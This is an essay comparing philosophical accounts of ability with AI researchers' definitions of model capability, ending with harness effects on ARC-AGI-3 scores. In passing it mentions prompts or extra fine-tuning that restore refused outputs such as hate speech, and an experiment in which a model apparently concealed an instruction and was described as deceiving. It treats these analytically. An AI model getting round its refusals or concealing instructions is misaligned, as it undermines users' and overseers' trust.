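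In the table, "standing" means Honoré's general "can", Mele's general practical ability, Whittle's global ability, Vihvelin's narrow ability and Maier's general ability. "Here and now" means Honoré's particular "can", Mele's specific ability, Whittle's local ability, Vihvelin's wide ability and Maier's options. "Disputed" means the philosopher's account doesn't settle the answer. Suppose the pianist tries to play a piece she knows well and hits the wrong notes, the beginner was aiming at the hole, and the aversion to candy is lasting.

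| | Honoré | Mele | Whittle | Vihvelin | Maier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golfer in his office | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only |
| Drunk pianist at a piano | Standing only | Standing; here and now disputed | Standing only | Neither | Standing only |
| Good golfer who misses an easy putt | Standing only | Both | Standing; here and now disputed | Both | Standing; here and now disputed |
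| Beginner's hole-in-one | Here and now only | Here and now only, as a simple ability | Not standing; here and now disputed | Neither | Here and now only |
| Man averse to the candy | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Both | Neither |
| Jones and the flat battery | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only |

All five formulations agree about Mele, who lacks only a golf course, and Jones, who lacks only a charged battery. They disagree when the obstacle is inside the person, or when the result of an attempt doesn't match the person's skill.

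### Whether being drunk counts against competence

Only Vihvelin denies that the drunk pianist has the standing ability. On her account, a narrow ability requires the physical and psychological capacity to use one's skill, and the pianist has temporarily lost that capacity. Honoré judges the ability by how the pianist usually does when she tries, and she is usually sober. Maier would treat the wine like Rachel's novocaine, which took away only her option of speaking Mandarin.

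Part of this disagreement arises because the table reduces Vihvelin's three levels to two. If the table used skill instead of narrow ability, Vihvelin would agree that the pianist has the standing ability.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether the wine counts as part of the pianist's condition or part of her circumstances. Manley and Wasserman, whose idea of a suitable proportion Whittle borrows, require the object to have its actual intrinsic properties at the start of every case. If Whittle followed that rule, the pianist would be drunk in every case and would lack even the global ability. Whittle gets a different answer because she treats the wine as a circumstance that can vary, like the presence of Sally's aunt.

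If a person's physical condition can vary across the relevant circumstances, we need to specify how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common defence of the view that knowing how to do something implies being able to do it. On this defence, the retired ski instructor is still able to ski in one sense, because he would succeed in some relevant circumstances, even if not in his actual ones. But if those circumstances include having a younger body, someone who remembered how to do something could never lose the ability through physical decline.

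Honoré and Maier can distinguish the pianist from the instructor by counting occasions, since she is usually fit to play and he is never fit to ski. This method fails if the pianist is drunk three hundred days a year. She is then unfit to play on most days, but it would be more natural to say that she can play and is usually too drunk to than to say that she can't play. Vihvelin can easily describe her as having the skill all year and the narrow ability for about two months.

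Mele's cell is disputed because specific ability is usually explained as general ability plus opportunity. This implies that the drunk pianist can play the piece now, since she has the competence and a piano, but she can't. Gardner distinguishes impediments that belong to the person from those that belong to her circumstances. By that standard, the wine affects her capacity, not her opportunity, which counts against solving the problem by treating sobriety as part of the opportunity.

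Another repair would follow the philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Kittle quotes as requiring that the agent have the necessary skills and that nothing "interferes with or prevents" her from using them. Wine interferes with playing as much as a locked lid does, so this requirement gives the right answer about the pianist. But it no longer distinguishes a missing opportunity from anything else that might stop her.

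### Whether one attempt settles the matter

On Honoré's particular test, the beginner could hit a hole-in-one, because she tried and succeeded, and the good golfer couldn't hole her putt, because she tried and failed. Vihvelin reverses both answers. The beginner relied on luck, so she lacked the narrow ability and therefore the wide one. The good golfer had the skill, was fit to use it and had nothing in her way, so she had both abilities.

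Mele agrees with Honoré about the beginner and with Vihvelin about the good golfer. The beginner's shot proves that she had a simple ability, though not an intentional one. But his distinctions do not imply that a single failure proves inability, and the good golfer had both the competence and the opportunity. Maier also holds that the beginner had the option, but leaves open whether the good golfer did.

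Honoré and Maier have the same entry for the beginner, but their entries would differ if she had only been trying to reach the green. Honoré's test would not apply, because she would not have attempted a hole-in-one. For Maier, the hole-in-one would still have been one of her options, simply because she made it.

Whittle's account shows that Vihvelin and Honoré disagree about how much of what happened to count as part of the occasion. If we let each golfer's swing vary as it normally does, the good golfer succeeds in most cases and the beginner in hardly any, as Vihvelin would say. If we hold their exact swings fixed, we get Honoré's result instead.

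Schwarz mentions an analysis of the practical "can" that also yields Honoré's answer about the putt, but for a different reason. On this analysis, someone can do a thing if she does it in the closest worlds in which she wills to do it, leaving out worlds that speakers may properly ignore. We usually ignore remote mishaps, such as the possibility that a doctor reaching for a packet of medicine has undiagnosed epilepsy and is about to have a seizure. But we may never ignore the actual world. So if the good golfer is about to miss, it is already false that she can hole the putt, even though nobody has reason to doubt it yet.

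This would explain why spectators who were sure she could hole the putt might change their minds when she misses. But it makes Austin's reaction to his own putt harder to explain, because he saw the miss and still insisted he could have holed it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have disagreed about whether the conditional analysis should concern what someone *would* do if she tried or what she *might* do. The "might" version counts the good golfer as able to hole her putt, if we treat worlds where it drops as no further away than the actual one. But it also implies that the beginner is able to hit a hole-in-one every time she plays, since she might hole her tee shot whenever she tries. That is much less plausible than saying that she was able to once.

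### Whether an inner obstacle removes an opportunity

Vihvelin and Maier disagree completely about the man and the candy. Vihvelin gives him both the narrow and the wide ability to take it, and says he lacks only the ability to choose it for a reason. Maier holds that taking the candy is not an option for the man, and because the aversion is lasting, it isn't generally an option either. If the aversion were a passing mood, Maier would say he had only the standing ability.

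Neither Vihvelin nor Maier treats the aversion as a missing opportunity. Vihvelin's opportunities are external, so an aversion can't take one away. For Maier, anything that closes off the action removes the option, whether the obstacle is inside the person or outside.

Vihvelin's verdict is a little surprising, because Clarke reports that on her account pathological fears can take away narrow abilities. Perhaps she could distinguish two effects of fear. Someone who chooses to climb a ladder and then freezes halfway up has lost the narrow ability to climb it, whereas the man with the aversion never makes the choice.

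Another of Clarke's examples, John, is hard to classify. He can form an intention to do something but can't begin to carry it out, so on Vihvelin's definition of trying, he can't try. Yet he might well succeed every time he did try, in which case he would have the narrow ability under her formula. Clarke doubts that John has it, and it seems odd to say that someone who can't lift a foot is able to climb a ladder while someone who freezes halfway up is not.

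Clarke rejects the principle that nobody can do what he can't choose to do, which may seem to imply Maier's verdict and which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm apparently held in some form. Clarke's reason is that people sometimes do things without first choosing to. In a dark cinema, for example, the man might take a red candy in a handful of mixed ones without knowing it. His aversion prevents him only from taking a candy *as* a red candy, which is an intentional ability in Mele's sense.

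The same dispute arises for the more careful definition in *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020). Schwarz requires that an available decision would bring the action about, where a decision is available if some possible variation in the person's beliefs and desires would lead to it. He requires a decision because, if any change in her psychological state were enough, believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia would count as something she can do, since one possible change is coming to believe it. In a footnote he asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a "possible variation" for someone with severe arachnophobia, and leaves the question open. If such a desire counts as a possible variation, the man can take the candy, as Vihvelin says, and if it doesn't, Maier is right.

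The other three accounts don't settle the case either. Honoré's tests require an attempt, and the man never makes one. On the usual gloss of Mele's view, he lacks the specific ability only if he lacks the general ability or the opportunity. He has the opportunity, so he lacks the specific ability only if the aversion takes away the general ability, and Mele's distinctions don't determine whether it does. He would pass by Whittle's definitions if we test him only in cases where he decides to take the candy. But he can't decide to take it, any more than Alice can decide to pick up a spider, and the definitions don't settle whether that matters.

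Maier's answer may seem to excuse too many people. If an aversion can make a man unable to take candy, perhaps cowardice makes a coward unable to face danger, and then we could hardly criticise him for running away. Gardner accepts that cowardice is a real incapacity but argues that the coward still has a reason to stand his ground. If he had no such reason, running away wouldn't show him to be a coward. So we can accept that inner obstacles take away a person's abilities and still hold that he has reasons to act, though this leaves open whether the obstacles excuse him.

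### Four criteria

The table shows where the formulations differ, but a formulation can classify every case sensibly and still explain little. We can also compare them by whether they distinguish competence from opportunity, how they classify temporary unfitness, how they treat luck, and whether they explain how general and specific ability are related without presupposing the concept of ability.

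Mele and Vihvelin distinguish competence from opportunity most clearly, because they make opportunity a separate requirement. Honoré compares how someone usually does with how she did this time, so Jones and the good golfer get the same entry, although the golfer had everything she needed and Jones had no battery. Maier similarly gives Jones the same entry as the drunk pianist, who has her instrument in front of her. Whittle's local abilities require an opportunity only if she meets Kittle's objection by adding that the circumstances must be actual. Even then, we can't tell just from someone's lack of a local ability whether she lacked an opportunity.

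Temporary unfitness is easiest to classify if we ask what would help. Jones needs a charger, the pianist needs a night's sleep, and someone who has never played needs lessons. Only Vihvelin separates all three, because on her account Jones lacks just the wide ability, the pianist also lacks the narrow ability, and the person who never learned lacks the skill as well. Honoré, Whittle and Maier correctly imply that the pianist can't play now, but they don't distinguish her need for sleep from Jones's need for a charger. Vihvelin's advantage comes more from her three levels than from her formula, which had trouble with sleepers and with Sam's loose nerves.

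An account that handles luck well must distinguish the beginner from Whittle's Sally, who reliably clears a five-foot bar in one fortunate set of circumstances and almost never otherwise. Neither has the standing ability, but only the beginner was lucky. Honoré and Maier give both only a here-and-now ability. Mele can say that Sally clears the bar intentionally and that the beginner had only a simple ability. Whittle can say that only Sally's success is reliable in the circumstances, but she loses this contrast if she holds the beginner's exact swing fixed. Vihvelin rules out the beginner by requiring that the agent not depend too much on luck, so on her account there is no sense in which the beginner was able to do what she did.

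None of the five formulations explains much about what distinguishes skill from luck. Ellen Fridland, whose work on skill the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks skilled people have "strategic control", meaning they can adjust what they do to suit their goals. If someone moved the hole two feet to the left, the good golfer would change her aim and probably hole the putt. The beginner would have about the same chance of holing another putt wherever the hole was. This test doesn't depend on how either golfer's last shot turned out, so it could support Mele's idea of control or Vihvelin's exclusion of luck.

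The last criterion is the hardest to meet. According to the encyclopedia, the conditional analysis would be a real theory of ability if it were true, because it states when someone has an ability without mentioning ability. Mele and Maier each in effect assume one kind of ability to explain the other. Mele takes general ability for granted, and Maier leaves options, which are very close to specific abilities, unanalysed.

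Vihvelin tries to explain both narrow ability and the step from narrow to wide, but the notion of interference makes her formula somewhat circular, and the formula may also be false. Clarke borrows Stephen Yablo's example of a soft-boiled egg that would bounce if someone dropped it and it kept its shape. Vihvelin's account of dispositions therefore seems to imply that the egg is disposed to bounce, although it would actually splatter.

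Honoré's tests are defined only in terms of trying and succeeding, so they don't assume ability. They also make the relation between the general and the particular "can" simple, since the general "can" concerns many attempts and the particular "can" concerns one. But they don't explain anything about people who don't try.

Whittle avoids Honoré's dependence on actual attempts by counting possible cases, and she relates global and local abilities by how much we hold fixed. Her definitions don't mention ability either, but they are difficult to apply. For the man with the aversion, we have to settle whether the relevant cases are those in which he has already decided to take the candy. If we exclude those cases because he could never decide to take it, we have relied on a judgment about what he is able to do.

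## How AI researchers have defined a model's capability, 2024 to 2026

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. When people test a model by giving it tasks, they record what it did with certain inputs in one set-up, but a claim about its capability is about what it can do, including with inputs nobody has tried.

A small change to a task can affect how well a model performs it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, mentions that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) counted less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. A person who can count to 100 doesn't have this difficulty.

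According to the survey, researchers have no agreed definition of "capability". Most assume that a model has a capability if it does well on tasks that seem to require it. But different groups choose different test items and disagree about, for example, whether a model can reason about other people's beliefs. A low score may also have several explanations: the model may be unable to do the task, it may have misread what the user wanted, or its developer may have trained it not to comply.

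Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance for similar reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs, but only because the question's wording confuses her. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format but assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

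Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the instructions, examples and tools with which a tester draws out a capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation. It reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

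Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), apply a repaired version of the conditional analysis of ability to machine learning models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* In their rough version, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

They begin with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, we have to choose some vases and decide what counts as a correct answer. We also have to decide on the lighting, how long he may look and whether he may pick the vases up. With a language model, the vases correspond to "queries", such as pairs of numbers to add, and the lighting to "background conditions". These include the prompt, the text that puts the query to the model.

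A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. By chance it could give any answer that a language model gives, but very few claims about what it can do would be true. A single failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since a person doesn't lose an ability when someone dims the lights. They think most practitioners therefore assume that a model can do something if there are *some* background conditions in which it does so reliably.

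But even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these vases, or he may be picking out damaged vases in a collection where the forgeries happen to be damaged. Similarly, if a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. BERT, an early language model, also scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others by relying largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on items that researchers had designed to make those shortcuts fail.

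Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by adding a condition about what the model is doing. Slightly rephrased, their definition is:

*M is able to do A if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at doing A, then M succeeds in doing A.*

The label "trying" refers to the part about explanation. A good explanation of an output predicts what the model would have produced from other inputs, so the proposed test checks whether the output changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

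If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". A model following an instruction to answer 57 fails the first part of this test, and one following an instruction to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model can pass both parts and still get the sum wrong, as a person can.

The evaluator discards the outputs on which the model wasn't trying and counts successes among the rest. Suppose a model tries on 600 of 1,000 sums and gets 570 of those 600 right. Its success rate is then 95%, not the 57% it would be across all 1,000. Harding and Sharadin set no threshold for reliability, because the appropriate threshold depends on the capability. For example, we may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in even one situation. They also warn against relying on the result when a model tried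 on only a narrow range of queries.

This test can discard errors that should count against a model. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 sums right, and its correct answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, but its wrong answers change. The second part of the test then classifies all 300 errors as cases of not trying, which raises the model's success rate to 100%. But a person who gets a different wrong answer each time she attempts a hard sum is still trying to do it.

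Harding and Sharadin allow for other ways to apply their definition besides the test. They point out that in translation almost any change to the input is relevant, and that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. They think researchers may have to look at the computations inside the model in such cases.

Because of the word "some" in the definition, one favourable prompt is enough to establish a capability, while ruling one out would require trying every prompt, which no tester can do. The definition also affects how we should compare models. HELM, a large evaluation project, deliberately gave every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin would instead give each model the prompts that suit it best, as long as it is trying to do the task and not just repeating an answer contained in the prompt.

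### Filters and refusals

Suppose a company runs a model behind a perfect content filter, a separate program that blocks harmful outputs before users see them. Harding and Sharadin say the filter masks the model's generic capability, and that the model lacks only a "deployment-specific" one. It is also possible to have a specific ability without the general one. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has memorised, he can spot forgeries there without being able to spot them in general.

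They present this as the contrast between generic and specific ability, and give hitting a home run on the next pitch as an example of a specific ability. But a deployment is a type of setting, not a particular occasion like the next pitch. A model can be capable of working in that setting when nobody is running it, just as Marvin can memorise cards to his song when he is sitting in a silent room. Deployment-specific capabilities are therefore closer to Kittle's limited-range abilities than to specific abilities in the usual sense.

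Refusals are harder to classify than filters because they come from the model itself. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further to produce more of the outputs people prefer and fewer harmful ones. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often the model tries to produce hate speech, not whether it would succeed if it tried. Their evidence is that a cleverly chosen prompt or a little more fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back.

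If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, we would want to say that it had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as with Lehrer's man with the red candy. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt the amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires a practically available action that would lead to success if the model tried it. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it.

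This suggestion partly answers Kearl and Wallace, who objected that "available" assumes the ability to try. Researchers can estimate a probability without assuming anything about abilities. But the probability of an output also measures the model's tendency to produce it. If a low probability makes an action unavailable, then a model that hardly ever writes hate speech is hardly able to write it, and Harding and Sharadin wanted to distinguish those two claims. In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023), a reply to Mandelkern and colleagues, Kittle attributes the force of cases like Lehrer's partly to the structure of conditional analyses based on trying.

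Other researchers seem to have adopted Harding and Sharadin's definition more often than they have disputed it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, adopts both the definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Auditors also need to know what a system could do if its circumstances changed. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define three sets of capabilities in terms of a system's "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities in its environment that let it affect the world:

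- *Absolute capabilities* are the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, with its present affordances in its present environment.
- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus those that it could gain by obtaining further affordances from where it is now.

A trained system in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A system running without an internet connection may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but not the contextual one. In the example of a reachable capability, GPT-4 can't add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with web access it could find a calculator.

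Absolute capability resembles general ability, and contextual capability resembles specific ability. The system without a connection, like Mele in his office, has a competence but lacks an opportunity to use it. Reachable capability resembles that of a tennis player who has no racquet but could walk to a shop and buy one. It differs from Maier's potentiality because buying a racquet gives the player an opportunity, whereas taking Mandarin lessons gives someone a new general ability.

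Absolute capability and general ability don't match exactly. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" includes a calculator, so six-digit addition is one of GPT-4's absolute capabilities even though GPT-4 can't do it unaided. General ability allows for ordinary equipment, but not for equipment like the piano that turned random taps into Chopin.

Sharkey and colleagues also don't require reliability. They exclude the random behaviour of an untrained system, but a lucky guess by a trained one could still count as something it "could exhibit". In that respect their definition is closer to Mele's simple ability.

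Sharkey and colleagues use the distinction between absolute and contextual capabilities to decide when a system should be audited. While a system learns from a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, although all it can do at that moment is predict the text in front of it. Connecting it to the internet or releasing it to the public would then suddenly expand its contextual capabilities without changing its absolute ones. They therefore recommend an audit before anyone gives a system new affordances. They treat refusal separately, as a "propensity", so a model that declines to write offensive text still has the capability if a user can get round the refusal with a suitable prompt.

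### Domains, protocols and profiles

A capability claim can also specify the inputs it covers. *Foundational Challenges* suggests writing such claims in the form:

*f|A ≈ g*

Here *f* is the model, *g* is a function that performs the task perfectly, and *A* is a set of inputs. The formula means that the model's outputs are close to those of *g* for every input in *A*. If *g* is addition and *A* contains only pairs of three-digit numbers, a model can satisfy the formula whether or not it can add six-digit numbers. Dan, the learner who can drive only on wide, empty roads, has a capability limited in this way.

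The survey discusses two alternative definitions. Under the first, a model can add if it contains a circuit that computes sums, even if that circuit is never active. This approach could reveal dangerous capabilities that a model never shows, but researchers still have trouble identifying such circuits. Under the second, capabilities are the underlying factors that best explain why some models do better than others across many tests.

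*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Two testers who use different protocols can then report different capabilities without contradicting each other. This definition makes claims easy to check, but a user who works in other conditions learns little from them.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability a little more broadly, as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) defines it as a named behaviour of a model and includes the strength of the evidence in each capability claim.

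Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make the most elaborate attempt to infer a lasting competence from test results, in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They compare a model to a high jumper. We learn little from knowing that an athlete clears 85% of her jumps unless we also know the height of the bar. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

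To find out where the bar was, they took 19,535 items from existing tests and had two language models rate how much each item demands of various capabilities, such as memory and social understanding, from 0 to 5. They began with 18 capabilities, dropped two on which the raters disagreed too much, and merged the rest into eight. For an item that makes a demand of level *d* on one capability, a system at level *c* passes with probability:

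*P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + c − d))*

The number *α* adjusts for how well the system does overall. If *α* is 0 and the system is at level 3, it passes 73% of items at level 2, half of those at level 3 and 27% of those at level 4. When an item makes several demands, another rule determines how far strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another.

Prunty and colleagues then infer a system's level on each capability from its passes and failures. This gives a range of estimates instead of a single score, and the range is wider where the items provide less evidence. The battery has no items at level 5 and few at level 4, so a prediction about very demanding work would go beyond most of the evidence.

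A capability can be treated as all-or-nothing instead of as a level. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on a theory of capability, describes a model from educational testing in which a person either has or lacks each skill. Answering "3 + 4 − 1", for example, takes addition and subtraction. The model includes the chance that someone with both skills gets the item wrong, which covers cases like Austin's missed putt, and the chance that someone without them gets it right, which covers cases like the beginner's hole-in-one.

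We also can't assume that the name of a human ability refers to a single capability in a model. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how 52 small models ranked on different tests. The rankings on three tests of summarising differed so much that each test fell into a separate group, so "able to summarise" may not describe a single capability in those models.

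The main definitions differ in what they hold fixed:

| Definition | Held fixed | Allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and Sharadin | The weights, the task and the standard of success | Prompts and other background conditions; one favourable set is enough |
| Sharkey and colleagues, absolute | The system | Affordances, without limit |
| Sharkey and colleagues, contextual | The system, its affordances and its surroundings now | Which of the possible behaviours it shows |
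| *Foundational Challenges*, domain | The model and the set of inputs | The particular input within the set |
| Hoscilowicz | The whole test protocol | Nothing that the protocol specifies |
| Prunty and colleagues | The test items, the ratings of their demands and the scale | The task, including new ones with known demands |

Only contextual capability depends on what is true of the system at this moment. The other definitions describe capabilities that a system can have while nobody is using it, so they all define general ability in the broad sense, though over wider or narrower ranges.

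### Whether a model can try

Most philosophical accounts of ability are about agents. Maier's options belong to agents, and the conditional analysis requires someone to try. If a language model isn't an agent, these accounts may not apply to it.

Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents or really try to do things. They call models "non-agents" for convenience and say that their argument doesn't depend on whether "trying" is the right word. This is reasonable, since we can say that a calculator adds without deciding whether it tries to. Language models need the extra condition of trying because they can respond to one prompt in many ways. Pressing a calculator's keys determines which sum it will do, but a language model might respond to a sum with a poem, which isn't evidence that it is bad at addition. We can distinguish doing a sum badly from doing something else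 without supposing that the model has a will.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have both. On one popular theory, for instance, to believe or want something is just to have the right dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances.

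Others think researchers attribute intentions too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses an experiment in which a company's model was instructed to write positive comments about the company's research on electric vehicles. The model later failed to mention the instruction, and the experimenters concluded that it had deceived someone spontaneously. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects that findings like this often don't justify such mentalistic language. Hoscilowicz likewise uses words such as "deception" only as labels for types of output, because many incompatible accounts of what happens inside a system can fit the same outputs.

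*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why the evidence is weak. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer what it believes from what it does. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two would explain the same behaviour.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a system could have beliefs and desires even if nobody could tell which ones it had. Harding and Sharadin's test avoids much of the difficulty, because it depends only on whether an output tracks a particular task, such as adding two numbers. That is enough to apply the conditional analysis, but it doesn't show that a model has options in Maier's sense, which belong to someone who can deliberate about what to do.

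### What "the model" refers to

A claim that a model can do something might be about its weights, the weights plus a harness, or the product a company sells. A harness is the software that feeds a model input, manages its memory and gives it tools. The product may add filters and standing instructions that users never see.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that its weights and design define. This function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. It can't produce a sentence without software that chooses tokens according to their scores. Harding and Sharadin count that software among the background conditions. On this view, fine-tuning creates a different model because it changes the weights.

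They regard the model's boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. This has an odd consequence when a commercial product has a filter that only the developer's staff can switch off. For outsiders, the filter is part of the model, so the model lacks the capability that the filter blocks, but for the staff the same model has it.

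Sharkey and colleagues draw the boundary more widely. Their "AI system" includes standing instructions, databases the model can consult and software that connects several models, because all of these can change what the system does. For example, a model with no information about a hacking tool may be able to use it once its instructions include the tool's manual. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the single model is a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware.

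*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) questions whether "it" refers to one thing, since a conversation may involve several copies of a model, restored versions and changing hardware. This is a bigger problem for claims about consciousness than for claims about capability, because copies with the same weights compute the same function, so if one copy can add, all of them can.

The more a definition includes in the system, the harder it is to tell which part is responsible for an ability. *Foundational Challenges* describes a model that can add and is then given a prompt explaining how to multiply by repeated addition. The prompt may have revealed an ability to multiply or created one. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model could multiply all along, because there was always a prompt with which it would reliably succeed. That definition seems too broad if it counts prompts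 that spell out every step.

The survey suggests that game theory might help divide the credit. The Shapley value gives each component the average of what it adds over every possible order of assembling the system. Suppose a model alone solves 20 problems out of 100, a calculator alone solves none, and together they solve 80. The model adds 20 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its share is 50 and the calculator's is 30. But dividing the credit this way doesn't settle whether the model can solve the problems, just as dividing it between the patient and her special keyboard wouldn't have settled whether she could write.

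The model's boundary also determines what counts as an opportunity. If "the model" means only the weights, a calculator is external to it, like a tennis player's racquet, and removing the calculator takes away only an opportunity. Removing it changes the model itself if "the model" also includes the harness, because the calculator is then part of the model. Two people who agree about everything a system does can therefore disagree about whether it has lost a general ability or only a specific one.

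## What each formulation says about an AI model

Honoré, Mele, Whittle, Vihvelin and Maier had people in mind, and it is usually obvious where a person ends and her equipment begins. Because the boundary between an AI model and its equipment is less obvious, the first of the four cases below appears in the table three times, each time with a different boundary.

That case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based computer games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation created the games and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on them in September 2026 with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. So there must be games that Astra plays much better with the adapter. Suppose it is playing one of these games badly in the Standard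 harness.

In the second case, a model writes a correct program but has no tool to run it. In the third, a released model never gives users a certain kind of answer, either because a separate filter blocks it or because training has made the model decline. In the fourth, a model succeeds at a task despite having only a 5% chance of success on each attempt.

"Standing" and "here and now" mean the same as in the human cases. Except where noted, "the model" means the weights. "Trying" has Harding and Sharadin's thin sense. In the last column, we assume for the sake of argument that a model can have options.

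| | Honoré | Mele | Whittle | Vihvelin | Maier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing well in the Standard harness: the weights | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only |
| The same: a running copy in mid-game, including its working memory | Standing only | Standing; here and now disputed | Standing only | Neither | Standing only |
| The same: the weights plus the harness | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
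| Running a program without a tool | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only |
| Giving an answer that an outside filter blocks | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only | Standing only |
| Giving an answer that training makes the model decline to give | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Both | Neither |
| Succeeding once at a 5% chance | Here and now only | Here and now; standing disputed | Not standing; here and now disputed | Neither | Here and now only |

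### One model, two harnesses

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". With the Standard harness it scored 54.8% at "high", so the gap between harnesses at the same setting is about 45 points.

These scores compare the number of actions a player needs with the number that people need, so they are not percentages of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are harder than the semi-private ones ARC Prize used for Astra. A model that scores 62.7% can therefore play the games to some extent, and the action at issue is playing them *well*.

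OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why a harness can matter so much. OpenAI was puzzled by the poor performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran Sol with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised a long history instead of cutting it off (a method OpenAI calls compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

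OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran Astra with the same two features and found a larger gap. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

If the model is its weights, this is a gap in opportunity. Copies of the same weights are intrinsic duplicates, so on Vihvelin's account they have the same narrow abilities in any harness, and only their wide abilities can differ. Mele can say that Astra has the competence but lacks the circumstances it needs. For Honoré, Whittle and Maier, the answer depends on which circumstances count as usual. OpenAI retains reasoning and uses compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so it is fair to say that Astra usually has the adapter's advantages. Someone who had only run it in the Standard harness might disagree, but the pianist in a prison without a piano still has the general ability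 to play.

Some harnesses would let any model play well, just as the piano that turns random taps into Chopin would let anyone produce a nocturne. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill in the first game presumably belonged to the people who built the harness. At most, Opus 4.6 had a limited-range ability to play that game with help designed for it. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for particular games. It preserves what the model has already worked out, so it is much closer to an ordinary racquet.

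But it is odd to count memory as equipment. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, though they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. If someone erased a chess player's thoughts after each move and let her keep only a few notes, we would say that she was impaired, not that she lacked an opportunity.

This explains the second row of the table. At the first move of a game, a copy of Astra in the Standard harness is identical to a copy in the adapter. By the fortieth move, one has its earlier reasoning to draw on, and the other has to work much of it out again. Their weights are still identical, but the running copies are not, if we count working memory as part of them. The copy without its earlier reasoning is then like the drunk pianist at her piano. It has kept its training but is temporarily in no condition to use it, so Vihvelin would deny it even the narrow ability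 to finish the game efficiently.

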